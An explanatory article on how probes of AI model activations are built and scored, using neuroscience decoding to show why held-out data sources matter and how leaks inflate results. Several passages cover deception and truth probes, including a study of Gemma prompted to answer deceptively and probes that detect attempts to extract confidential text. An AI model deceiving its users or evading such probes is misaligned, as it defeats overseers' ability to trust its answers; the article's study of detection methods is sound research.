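# Levels of generalisation in probing: what held-out inputs and held-out data sources show about what an AI model represents

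## Probes and the claims made from them

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another, and these numbers have no labels showing what they represent. A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the network's internal numbers, while the network stays fixed. Researchers have used probes to look for parts of speech in language models and object categories in vision models. More recently, they have looked for truthfulness and deception in chatbots, where a reliable probe would be useful for safety.

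According to *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021), neuroscientists were already training classifiers on brain recordings in the early 2000s, and several groups applied the method to artificial networks around 2016. When a probe succeeds, researchers tend to make a claim such as "the model represents truth". How well the result supports that claim depends partly on how well the probe performed, but much more on which inputs it was tested on.

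### Building and scoring a probe

Suppose an experimenter wants to probe a language model for truth. She collects short statements with known labels, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Japan" (false), and runs each one through the model. She records the activation, which is the vector of numbers the model computes at a chosen layer and position, such as the last word of the statement. She trains the probe on some of these activations and keeps the rest for the test.

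The usual probe is linear, and for a yes-or-no label it amounts to one line:

score = w·h + b

A linear probe gives an activation h the score w·h + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until true statements tend to score above zero and false ones below. For example, with two entries instead of the thousands in a real activation, if w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, a statement with activation h = (1.5, 0.4) scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 2.1, and the probe labels it true. With more than two classes, there is one such score per class. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote this version as softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Fitting such a classifier is a convex problem,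 meaning that training cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one, so a poor result is unlikely to be due to an unlucky training run.

Experimenters rarely know in advance which layer to probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses activations from before a model starts its answer to predict whether the answer will succeed. It trains a separate probe for every pair of layer and position, selects one, and runs only that one on the test set, once, because picking the layer by its test score would inflate the result. It also fits two probes without activations, one on the prompt's word frequencies and the other on its word count. If these predict success nearly as well, the activations add little.

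A common measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose four true statements, the positive examples, score 2.1, 1.4, 0.6 and −0.3, and four false ones score 0.9, −0.2, −0.8 and −1.5. The true statements at 2.1 and 1.4 each score above all four false ones, the one at 0.6 scores above three, and the one at −0.3 scores above two. The true statement therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible true-false pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

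Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cutoff. With the cutoff at zero, this probe classifies six of the eight statements correctly. Adding 2 to every score makes it classify all eight as true, which lowers accuracy to 50% but leaves the AUROC at 0.81, because AUROC measures only the ordering of the scores. Accuracy can therefore fall without any change in AUROC when unfamiliar data shifts all of a probe's scores together.

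### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on city statements it has not seen, and the experimenter writes that the model represents truth. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, complained that authors describe such results with words like "quality", "readability" and "usability", often without defining them. The experimenter's sentence contains at least four implicit claims.

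The researcher may mean only that the activations differ between true and false statements in a way that predicts the label. This is the information claim, and it can be true however complicated the mapping from activations to label is.

The availability claim is stronger because it requires that a simple readout, such as a linear one, can recover the label for new inputs. Her result directly supports this claim, at least for city statements of the kind she collected.

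Most readers will assume the concept claim, that the probe detects truth itself wherever truth applies, in chemistry as well as geography and in negated sentences as well as plain ones. A good result on statements about cities supports this claim much less than it supports narrower ones. "Paris" and "France" appear together in text far more often than "Paris" and "Japan", so a probe that detected familiar word pairings could score just as well on cities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, gives a similar example from grammar, where a probe for part of speech can succeed by detecting word frequency.

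The final claim, the use claim, is that the model's later processing relies on what the probe reads. If it does, changing that part of the activation should change what the model does next. The AUROC is not evidence for or against this claim, because the experimenter measured it without changing any activations.

### Representation as neuroscientists define it

Neuroscientists who are careful with the word "represent" include in its meaning the claim that the information is used. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) adopts a definition on which a pattern of activity represents something about the world if it serves to convey it to later processing, which uses it to produce successful behaviour. The definition comes from *Neural Representation And The Cortical Code* (deCharms and Zador, 2000), which gives a representation two parts, content and function,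 and argues for both with a thought experiment. Two neurons respond identically to moving images, but one of them has no axon, the fibre that would carry its signal onward. Their content is the same, but the neuron without an axon represents nothing to the animal because no other cell receives its signal. If it represents anything, it does so only for the scientist recording from it. Function without content is not enough either. A pacemaker cell that fires steadily ten times a second may be indispensable to a circuit and still carry no information about what the animal sees or does.

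The definition carries over fairly easily to AI models, with later layers in place of downstream brain regions and the model's output in place of behaviour. It is also far easier to test in AI models. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that experimenters can observe every unit of an artificial network and alter any of them, which no one can do with even the simplest animal.

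Probes can decode information that a model does not use to produce its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trains a linear probe on a model's final layer to predict the right answer on trials where the model gave a wrong one. The probe succeeds 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects and finds mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the prediction. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the activation that correspond to the objects, but swapping in activations from another image does not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the swap changes the prediction, although probes recover little about the count.

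A truth probe shows the same gap at the level of individual features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when it was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features. They ranked those features by how strongly the probe weights them, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and measured the flips on the other half, the first two figures were 12% and 8.5%, so the direction of the difference looks more reliable than its size. In both tests, much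 of what this probe reads had little effect on the answer.

Philosophers have set out similar conditions. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that activations bear information about a property and that the system use this information for its task. She tests the second condition by reducing the information while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, then checking whether the output gets worse. Her third condition is that a representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to her first two but drops the third. The standards for anything resembling belief are stricter still.

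### Why decodability alone is weak

Everything a person sees passes through the retina. A powerful enough decoder could therefore tell cats from dogs using retinal activity alone, but nobody concludes from this that the retina recognises cats. Neuroscientists call this the problem of "decoding from the retina". Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the retinal patterns for the two categories as "hopelessly entangled", so the recognition would happen in the decoder.

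Behind the problem lies a theorem, the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the label, Y the sentence and Z the activation. The model computes its activation from the sentence, so the activation can hold no more information about the label than the sentence already did.

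Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that the activations of BERT, an early language model, hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations, so the sentence can in principle be recovered from them. Because processing cannot add information, the activations must already hold everything the recovered sentence does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a close version of this assumption for the models behind today's chatbots. With probability one, different prompts give different activations at the last position. They found no two prompts with the same activations in about five billion comparisons, and they reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without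 an error from GPT-2's activations at a single layer.

If the text determines the label, the activations contain the information needed to recover it, so the information claim is almost uninformative as a finding. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers networks with random weights, so the claim holds even before training.

The ease of extracting the label does change from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error in naming the object fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the end, although information about the object cannot increase from layer to layer. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the same picture. The dump holds more information, but people can recognise the lion only from the photograph.

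Researchers prefer simple probes because a large nonlinear probe can do computation that the model has not done, or memorise its training set. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation. To measure that ability, they gave each word type a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which it could do only by memorising the labels. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. Control probes are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) subtracts their AUROC from that of the real probes.

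Pimentel and colleagues disagreed with this. They argued that if the aim is to estimate information, a stronger probe always gives a tighter estimate, and that penalising memory makes no sense when so much of knowing a language is memory. Given that aim, they seem to be right. But their measure leaves out how hard the information is to extract, and that difficulty affected their results. In six of eleven languages, BERT appeared to hold less information about parts of speech than fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory that is impossible. They attributed it to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data, and closed by urging the field to study ease of extraction, which is what the availability claim is about.

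Another reason to use a linear probe is that a single downstream neuron could perform the same readout. The probe matches the model's own computation imperfectly, because most steps between the layers of a language model are nonlinear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A linear probe's failure therefore does not show that the information is missing. Even a simple probe's success does not identify the concept it detects, because familiar word pairings may be represented as linearly as truth.

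### Five goals for a probe

Ivanova and colleagues proposed settling such disputes by asking what the researcher wants to know. They listed five goals and matched each to two design choices, the probe's direction and its expressivity. The direction is either decoding, which predicts the feature from the activations, or encoding, which predicts the activations from the feature. Expressivity is the range of functions the probe can fit.

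| Goal | Direction | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a feature is predictable at all | Decoder | No limit |
| Compare sets of features | Preferably encoder | No limit needed, but the sets must be comparable |
| Guide causal interventions | Either | No theoretical limit |
| Determine whether later processing could use a feature | Decoder | Only what later processing could plausibly compute; often linear |
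| Discover emergent structure | Either | Simple, since the form of the mapping is the hypothesis |

Three of the goals match claims already described. Predictability matches the information claim, usability matches the availability claim, and causal intervention is a way to support the use claim, with the probe showing where to intervene. None of the goals directly matches the concept claim. Comparing feature sets is the closest, because a researcher could test whether truth or familiar word pairing explains more of the activations, provided she has thought of the alternative explanation beforehand.

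The advice on a probe's direction and expressivity is sound, but it doesn't cover the choice of test data. Under the scheme, an AUROC of 0.95 on further city statements from the same list would count the same as an AUROC of 0.95 on chemistry statements written by someone else, though the second is far better evidence about truth. Belinkov remarked in the same year that the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition was "not well studied". For brain decoders, Kriegeskorte and Douglas had already made the level of generalisation tested central to interpretation. They distinguished success on new measurements of the same stimuli, on new stimuli from the same population, and on stimuli from a different population.

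## The three levels as neuroscientists drew them

Two brain recordings of a person looking at the same photograph differ, partly because of noise unrelated to the photograph. A decoder can fit this noise and do well on its training recordings even when they hold no information about the photograph, so neuroscientists test decoders on recordings left out of training. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use an example to show why it matters how those recordings differ from the training ones.

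### One cat and one dog

Their example starts with two pictures, one of a cat and one of a dog. An experimenter shows a subject each picture many times, trains a linear decoder on some of the recorded neural responses and tests it on the rest. If the decoder beats chance, the responses carry information about which picture the subject saw, but she can conclude very little else. Two different pictures evoke different responses in the retina, in early visual cortex and in the higher areas that respond to categories, so the decoder should work in all three, and it would probably also work with two pictures of cats.

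Using more pictures does not help if the training and test recordings come from the same pictures. A linear decoder has a weight for every measurement channel, so with 1,000 channels it can generally fit any division of 1,000 response patterns into two groups, including a random one. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore expect a cat/dog decoder to work even on responses from the retina if the test repeats the training pictures.

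To learn about the categories, the experimenter has to test the decoder on cats and dogs it wasn't trained on. A linear decoder should fail this test in the retina, where the patterns for the two categories are intermixed. If it succeeds in some other region, that region's responses must reflect something that separates cats in general from dogs in general. Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution that the categories can be called linearly separable in a region only if the decoder is so accurate that measurement noise could explain its remaining errors. Most decoders do better than chance but fall far short of that accuracy, so they show that some category information is linearly readable without establishing whether the categories are linearly separable.

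The decoder might also be using the shape of the ears or eyes. To find out, the experimenter could make artificial pictures that contain only some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If a decoder trained on photographs still works when only the ears differ, the region probably encodes something about ears. She could also train the decoder on brain activity recorded while people look at things and test it on activity recorded while they imagine them. In both cases the test stimuli come from a different population than the training stimuli, which is the third level.

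It is easy to mistake one level for another. *Decodable Spectral Structure of Input Noise in a Layered Cortical Spiking Network* describes a simulated piece of cortex that received five types of visual noise, called colours. At first, each colour had one noise pattern, shown at ten contrasts. When one contrast was left out, the decoder was tested on new recordings, but it had already been trained on the same pattern at the other nine contrasts. The researchers then generated ten patterns per colour and left out whole patterns. Accuracy in one layer was 30.5%, compared with 66.3% when training and test data shared a pattern. Chance was 20%, so the decoder had learned something about colour, but most of its earlier success came from recognising particular patterns.

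### What the test set samples

Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that the population sampled by the test set "defines the scope of the claims we can make". They state this rule for encoding models, which predict brain responses from stimuli, but it applies equally to decoders. If the test set contains only repeated recordings of responses to the training photographs, the results support a claim about those photographs. Testing on a new sample of natural photographs supports a claim about natural photographs in general, but a claim about drawings requires testing on drawings.

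Under this rule, the lowest level is sometimes enough. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether motor cortex distinguishes the five fingers of a hand can test the decoder on new recordings of the same five fingers, because her claim covers no others. The same kind of test would not be enough for a claim about all cats, dogs or true statements, because no experiment can include every one of them.

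A decoder may generalise to thousands of new pictures without providing any evidence about other people. Researchers usually fit a decoder to one person's brain so that it can use the fine detail of brain activity, which differs from person to person. To support a claim about people in general, they can predict the responses of someone left out of training, but then they lose the detail unique to each brain. Alternatively, they can fit a decoder for each person and treat the people as a random sample. Researchers in low-level vision often do neither and assume from experience that a few subjects are typical. For a probe, the counterpart of a new subject is a different AI model, whose activations the probe's weights do not fit.

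### New pictures of familiar things

The second level tests a decoder on new stimuli from the same population as its training stimuli, and how much this proves depends on how varied that population is. Many recent decoders use the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of functional MRI scans from eight people who between them viewed over 70,000 photographs. Functional MRI measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Some of the decoders turn a scan into a realistic picture of what the person was looking at, and researchers have described this as reconstructing images that were not in the decoder's training data.

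In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined how much the test images differed from the training images. When they mapped the photographs by the meaning of their captions, they found only about 40 clusters, each describable by a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test images largely shared these clusters, so a decoder could do well by choosing the right cluster and having the image generator produce a plausible picture to match.

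To test this, they removed one cluster at a time from training and checked whether the features predicted from brain activity were still closest to the correct cluster. For many clusters this happened 0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. With the same number of training images, the decoder did much better when the training and test clusters overlapped. The field's usual score, pairwise identification, hardly reflected the failure and often stayed above its chance level of 50%. It measures how often a prediction resembles the correct test image more than another test image. A decoder that predicts zebra features for a picture of a giraffe would pass most of these comparisons, because a zebra resembles a giraffe more than it resembles most other test images, such as a tennis match.

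Part of the reason is in the mathematics of linear regression. The decoders predict a list of image features ŷ from a brain scan with ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Shirakawa and colleagues show that the prediction always has the form

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training images and the brain scan determines only the multipliers m₁ to m_N. Every prediction is thus a mixture of training images. If these cover only a few topics, the decoder cannot produce a feature that none of them has, whatever the scan contains. In simulations, prediction for unseen clusters improved as the number of training clusters grew.

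They also tried two of the decoders on another dataset, whose designers had kept the training and test categories separate. The reconstructed images still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. The decoders produced realistic scenes even when the originals were simple geometric shapes. An older and simpler method reconstructed images faithfully from both datasets, so the second dataset's scans did not cause the poor results.

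Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, ran a stricter version of the cluster experiment. Removing a cluster can leave behind photographs with, say, an animal in the background, so they used human annotations of the objects in each photograph, grouped into 12 broad concepts such as "animal". For each concept, they removed every image containing it from one person's training data and tested only on images that contained it. They repeated this for four people and three decoders. Besides identification, they measured object recall, the share of objects from the removed concept that an object detector found in the reconstructions.

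| Decoder | Identification, concept in training | Identification, concept held out | Recall, concept in training | Recall, concept held out | Recall, held out with synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 91.7% | 82.5% | 0.330 | 0.073 | 0.273 |
| MindEye2 | 93.0% | 83.5% | 0.443 | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Brain-IT | 95.0% | 91.9% | 0.495 | 0.312 | 0.386 |

MindEye2 kept only 22% of its recall, although its identification score of 83.5% would seem good on its own. Removing the same number of random images that did not contain the concept had almost no effect, so the smaller training set does not explain the drop. MindEye2 and Brain-IT had also trained on scans of other people looking at the missing concept, but this did not make up for its absence from the target person's data.

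The last column helps explain what such a failure means. Kim and colleagues trained an encoding model without the target person's scans for the held-out concept, then used it to generate synthetic scans for pictures of that concept. Adding these to the training data tripled MindEye2's recall. The person's real test scans had not changed, so they must have contained information about the concept that the first decoder had not learned to extract. A low score on a held-out concept is therefore poor evidence that the brain does not encode it.

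The encoding model kept 87% of its recall without the concept in its training data. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the systems' prior knowledge. The encoding model starts from a vision network that already handles pictures of animals, so it only has to learn how image features relate to voxels. The decoder has to learn which brain patterns correspond to animals, but its training data contains none of those patterns. They note that the 87% and 22% come from two particular systems, so the comparison does not prove that encoding is inherently easier.

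### Shifting the images

A shift much smaller than a missing concept can also harm prediction. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded from the visual cortex of seven monkeys in 109 sessions, using 8,233 photographs. They fitted linear models to predict each neural response from the features of eight image-recognition networks, one network at a time. They held out a random quarter of the images for the ordinary test and, for the shifted test, the quarter with the highest value of one attribute (hue, saturation, contrast, intensity or colour temperature).

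Across the 40 combinations of network and attribute, the models kept between 20% and 66% of their ordinary performance in the shifted tests. Performance here means the share of explainable variation in the responses that the models predicted. Harvard SEAS's news report, *Evaluating how brains generalize*, gives the result as "about 20 percent", which is the figure for the worst combination.

The same photographs, shown to the same monkeys in the same sessions, make a second-level test when split at random but behave much more like a third-level test when split by colour. The difference between the two levels is therefore partly one of degree, which Madan and colleagues tried to measure. They used a vision network to find the training image most similar to each test image, then averaged the distances between these pairs. Predictions tended to be worse when the average distance was larger,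 with a rank correlation of −0.45. This was better than two other measures of shift, but the correlation is moderate and leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, changed the population of images more clearly. They brought back the eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset and showed them 284 mostly artificial images, including spiral gratings, coloured noise and single words. Because a new scanning session could also change the recordings, they compared the responses with those from two of the original sessions. Responses from the two original sessions overlapped, while responses to the new images formed a separate cluster, which suggests that the images caused the difference.

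Encoding models trained on the natural photographs predicted the new responses less well, in both early and higher visual areas. The researchers had corrected for the noise in each set of recordings, so noisier data does not explain the drop. On the artificial images, models built on networks that learned without human labels predicted the responses better than models built on networks trained with labels. The ordinary test had missed this difference, so it alone would have given researchers choosing between theories of vision no reason to prefer either kind.

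### Cross-decoding as a test of abstraction

Neuroscientists often deliberately train a decoder in one condition and test it unchanged in another, to find out whether the two conditions share a code. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews this method and illustrates it with a person who either sees or touches an apple and a banana. A brain region might distinguish the fruits by both sight and touch, but with unrelated patterns for each sense. A separate decoder for each sense would then succeed, but neither would work on the other sense. If a decoder trained on sight does work on touch, the region's response to the fruit is at least partly the same in both.

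In 2008, Dinstein and colleagues used the method with the hand gestures of rock, paper, scissors. In one region of parietal cortex, they could decode which gesture a person was making or watching, but a decoder trained on one condition failed on the other. One possible explanation is that the region contains two intermingled groups of neurons, one for each condition. Two years later, Oosterhof and colleagues reported successful transfer between performed and observed actions in the same region, which weakened that explanation. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the later study succeeded because it selected voxels in a better way.

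Successful transfer can show where and when a code becomes abstract. Reddy and colleagues trained decoders to tell tools, food, faces and buildings apart. The decoders transferred between seeing and imagining in higher visual cortex, but not in the lower areas that map the visual field. *Late Cross-Modal Biases in Neural Spatial Representations Revealed by EEG Decoding* (2026) measured electrical activity at the scalp while people saw or heard something at different locations. Decoders could read the location starting at 95 milliseconds for sights and 145 milliseconds for sounds. Transfer between the two senses became reliable only at about 205 milliseconds, so for a short time the brain carried the location for both senses without a detectable shared code.

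A transfer score depends on which candidates the decoder chooses between. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* reports decoders that were trained on what people perceived and tested on what they imagined. Pairwise accuracy was 84% when the three imagined scenes were the only candidates, and 72% when the candidates were the whole test set of 73. The researchers had rescaled the predictions using only those three scenes, and they think this exaggerated the differences between them. Above-chance transfer also does not show that two codes are identical, because a decoder can succeed when the patterns overlap only partly.

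### When transfer works in only one direction

Cross-decoding sometimes works better in one direction than the other. In 2009, Eger and colleagues found that a decoder trained on written digits could identify how many dots a person was looking at, while one trained on dots failed on digits. They took this as support for a theory in which only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots also respond to digits. Training on digits, unlike training on dots, would direct the decoder to these shared neurons.

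A difference in noise can also make transfer better in one direction than the other. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated two datasets with the same underlying response patterns and varied the noise in each. Each dataset had a grid of 900 voxels, 392 of which responded differently to two conditions, and 16 trials per condition. With equal noise, transfer was equally good in both directions. With unequal noise, training on the noisier dataset and testing on the cleaner one worked better than the reverse, by more than 10 percentage points when the difference in noise was large.

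This seems backwards, since clean data ought to make a better decoder. It does, but testing on clean data helps more. Consider a simpler classifier than the ones in their simulation. Suppose the two conditions evoke average patterns μ and −μ, where μ has length s across D voxels, and each voxel adds independent noise with standard deviation σ_train in the training data and σ_test in the test data. The classifier flips the sign of the training trials from the second condition and uses the average of all n trials as its weights. The strength of its signal relative to the noise on a test trial is then roughly

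s² / √(s²σ_test² + Dσ_train²σ_test²/n)

and its accuracy rises with this ratio. If the two datasets swap roles, the second term under the root stays the same, because it contains both noise levels. The first term contains only the noise in the test data, so the ratio is higher when the test data are the cleaner ones. For example, let s = 1, let D and n be equal and large, and let the noise levels be 2 and 0.5. Training on the noisy data and testing on the clean data gives an accuracy of about 81%. The reverse gives about 67%, although the two datasets contain identical patterns.

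Eger and colleagues' explanation remains possible. When van den Hurk and Op de Beeck made the informative voxels in one dataset a small subset of those in the other, training on the dataset with fewer informative voxels worked better even at equal noise. But researchers have to show that the noise levels are similar before they can conclude that this explanation applies, and in most published cases the levels clearly differed. Comparisons between imagined and seen pictures are a common example. In *NSD-Imagery*, a dataset of scans from people picturing images in their minds, the signal is weaker for imagined pictures than for seen ones.

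Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions, so that nobody can report only the better result. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also recommend reporting both, but would base the conclusion on the better direction. That is reasonable when the researcher knows beforehand which dataset is noisier, but choosing after seeing the results gives her two chances of a positive finding. The same problem can arise with probes. An AI model's activations contain no scanner noise, but sentences with the same label may vary more in length, topic and wording in one source than in another, which can make transfer between the two lopsided.

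## New measurements of the same inputs

When neuroscientists test a decoder on new brain recordings for the pictures it was trained on, they find out whether it learned the brain's response to those pictures or the noise in particular recordings. This question rarely arises for an artificial network. Its weights are fixed and it applies the same arithmetic each time, so running the same input again returns the same activations up to rounding error.

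The rounding error comes from storing numbers with a limited number of digits, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down both times, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the computations of AI providers, the order often depends on how many requests a server handles at once. Software that fixes the order gives identical results on the same hardware.

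In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much processing the same inputs again affects probes that classify sentiment and spam in three language models. In two of the models, with 32-bit numbers, changing how many inputs were processed together left at least 99.9% of the activations at the end of the prompt bit-for-bit identical. With a common 16-bit format, the activations typically changed by at most 1% of their length. Across all the settings, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications at the end of the prompt changed. Measuring the same inputs again therefore gives a probe almost no noise to generalise over.

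### What counts as a repeat

A second version of the same item, such as the same fact in different words, is the nearest equivalent to a second recording. How closely it resembles a repeated measurement depends on what differs between the two versions.

An experimenter can measure the same input again by recording the activation at another token (a word or piece of a word) in the same run, provided that token comes at or after the end of the statement. In the models behind today's chatbots, an activation reflects only the text up to its position. The activation at "Paris" in "Paris is in France" therefore contains no information about the claim that follows, so for a truth probe it counts as a different input.

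She can also put the fact into a new template, such as "Is it true that Paris is in France?" The new wording changes the model's activations by far more than rounding error. But the fact and its label are the same, so for a claim about truth, she is measuring the same fact again. The question counts as a new input only for a claim about templates, such as the claim that the probe works on questions as well as statements.

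The same goes for a paraphrase, though it is a harder test because it rewords each fact differently, whereas a template changes them all in a similar way. If the rewording alters the meaning, the label may change too, and then the paraphrase is no longer a repeat measurement of the same fact.

A newly sampled reply is a new input. Language models usually choose each token at random from a set of probabilities, so two replies to the same question can differ in wording, reasoning and correctness. Even when the model always takes the most likely token, rounding error can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and the texts then diverge. In Khatri's 16-bit runs, changing the number of inputs processed together led to different tokens in 25% of cases by the twentieth token. Across all settings, probe verdicts at the twentieth token changed in 12.9% of cases where the texts had diverged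 and 0.15% of cases where they had not. However, both replies still follow the same question, and a probe may have learned something about that question.

### How repeats get into the test set

Researchers usually test a probe at this level unintentionally, by storing each version of an item as a separate row of data and splitting the rows at random into training and test sets. With ten versions of each fact and 80% of the rows in training, the chance that a test row has no other version of its fact in training is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. The researchers can truthfully report that no test row appeared in training, even though nearly every fact in the test set did.

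To see how misleading this can be, suppose she has 200 facts, each written in ten templates, and tosses a coin to label each fact true or false, giving all ten versions the same label. Because the labels are random, no probe should be able to predict them better than chance for a fact it has not seen.

Suppose also that the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe then has 4,097 adjustable numbers, the 4,096 weights and the constant b, and each training row i gives it one equation to satisfy:

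w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ

Here yᵢ is +1 for true and −1 for false. Up to 4,097 such equations have a solution for any labels if the points are in general position, meaning that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. She has only 2,000 training rows, so the probe can fit them all.

Fitting the training rows does not guarantee success on an eleventh template. For that, the versions of a fact have to resemble each other. Suppose each activation is the sum of two parts of equal length, one that belongs to the fact and one that is different for every version, all pointing in random directions. Take a simple probe whose weights are the average of the true rows minus the average of the false ones. When it scores a familiar fact in the eleventh template, that fact's contribution to the weights pushes the score towards the right label. Counting this push as 1,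 everything else adds random variation with a standard deviation of about

√((200 + 20 + 220) / 4,096) ≈ 0.33

The 200 comes from the other facts, the 20 from what remains of the version-specific parts after averaging over ten templates, and the 220 from the new template. A push of three standard deviations gives about 99.9% accuracy, although the probe has learned only how the coin landed for each fact.

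If she splits by fact instead, training on 160 facts and testing on the other 40, the coin tosses for the test facts are unrelated to anything in training, and accuracy falls to 50%. It is harder for a probe to memorise coin tosses from real activations than from random directions, because related facts have similar activations. But experiments show that probes can still memorise a good deal.

### Control tasks

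The control tasks in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* test memorisation using words instead of facts. Each distinct word gets a random label, which stays the same every time the word occurs. Hewitt and Liang used 45 part-of-speech tags and almost 40,000 training sentences to probe ELMo, a 2018 language model.

The test sentences were new, but most of the words in them also occurred in training. A probe could therefore do well on the control task by identifying each word and outputting the tag it had in training. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

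| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network predicted random tags almost as accurately as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy alone is weak evidence about whether ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

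Later researchers questioned what the control measures. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that the ideal model for a control task is a lookup table, which returns a word's tag from training, or the most common tag if the word wasn't in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the same kind of control dropped substantially when the network had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can read the word's identity from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison already implied this, since the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with one layer and 65.2% with the other.

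High selectivity is evidence that a probe has not memorised word types, but a truth probe that relied on familiar word pairings could also be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

A random-label control for memorised items only works if all versions of an item share one random label. *The Model's Tell* (2026) used shuffled labels to check probes that detect attempts to extract confidential text from a model. When the probes were retrained on labels shuffled sample by sample, AUROC fell to about 0.5. The paper takes this as evidence that the original probes had not memorised specific samples. But shuffling sample by sample gives versions of the same item conflicting labels, so AUROC would fall to chance even if the original probes had relied on memorised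 items.

### Leaks in recent experiments

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used activations to predict whether a language model had correctly answered questions about scientists. Their dataset has several questions about each scientist, and scores were much lower when no scientist appeared in both the training and test data. On questions where a separate check indicated that Llama had the relevant knowledge, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 with a split by scientist. For Qwen on the full set of questions, the figures were 0.783 and 0.565. They also switched from single test sets to cross-validation for the split by scientist, so the shared scientists may not account for the whole difference.

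A leak can also push a score below chance. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe to detect when a text contradicts what the model has learned. Each example came in two nearly identical versions, one with a contradiction and one without. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe had learned the opposite label for a near-copy of the text it was tested on. Accuracy at one layer was 24% with the random split and 56% when Yen kept both versions in the same set.

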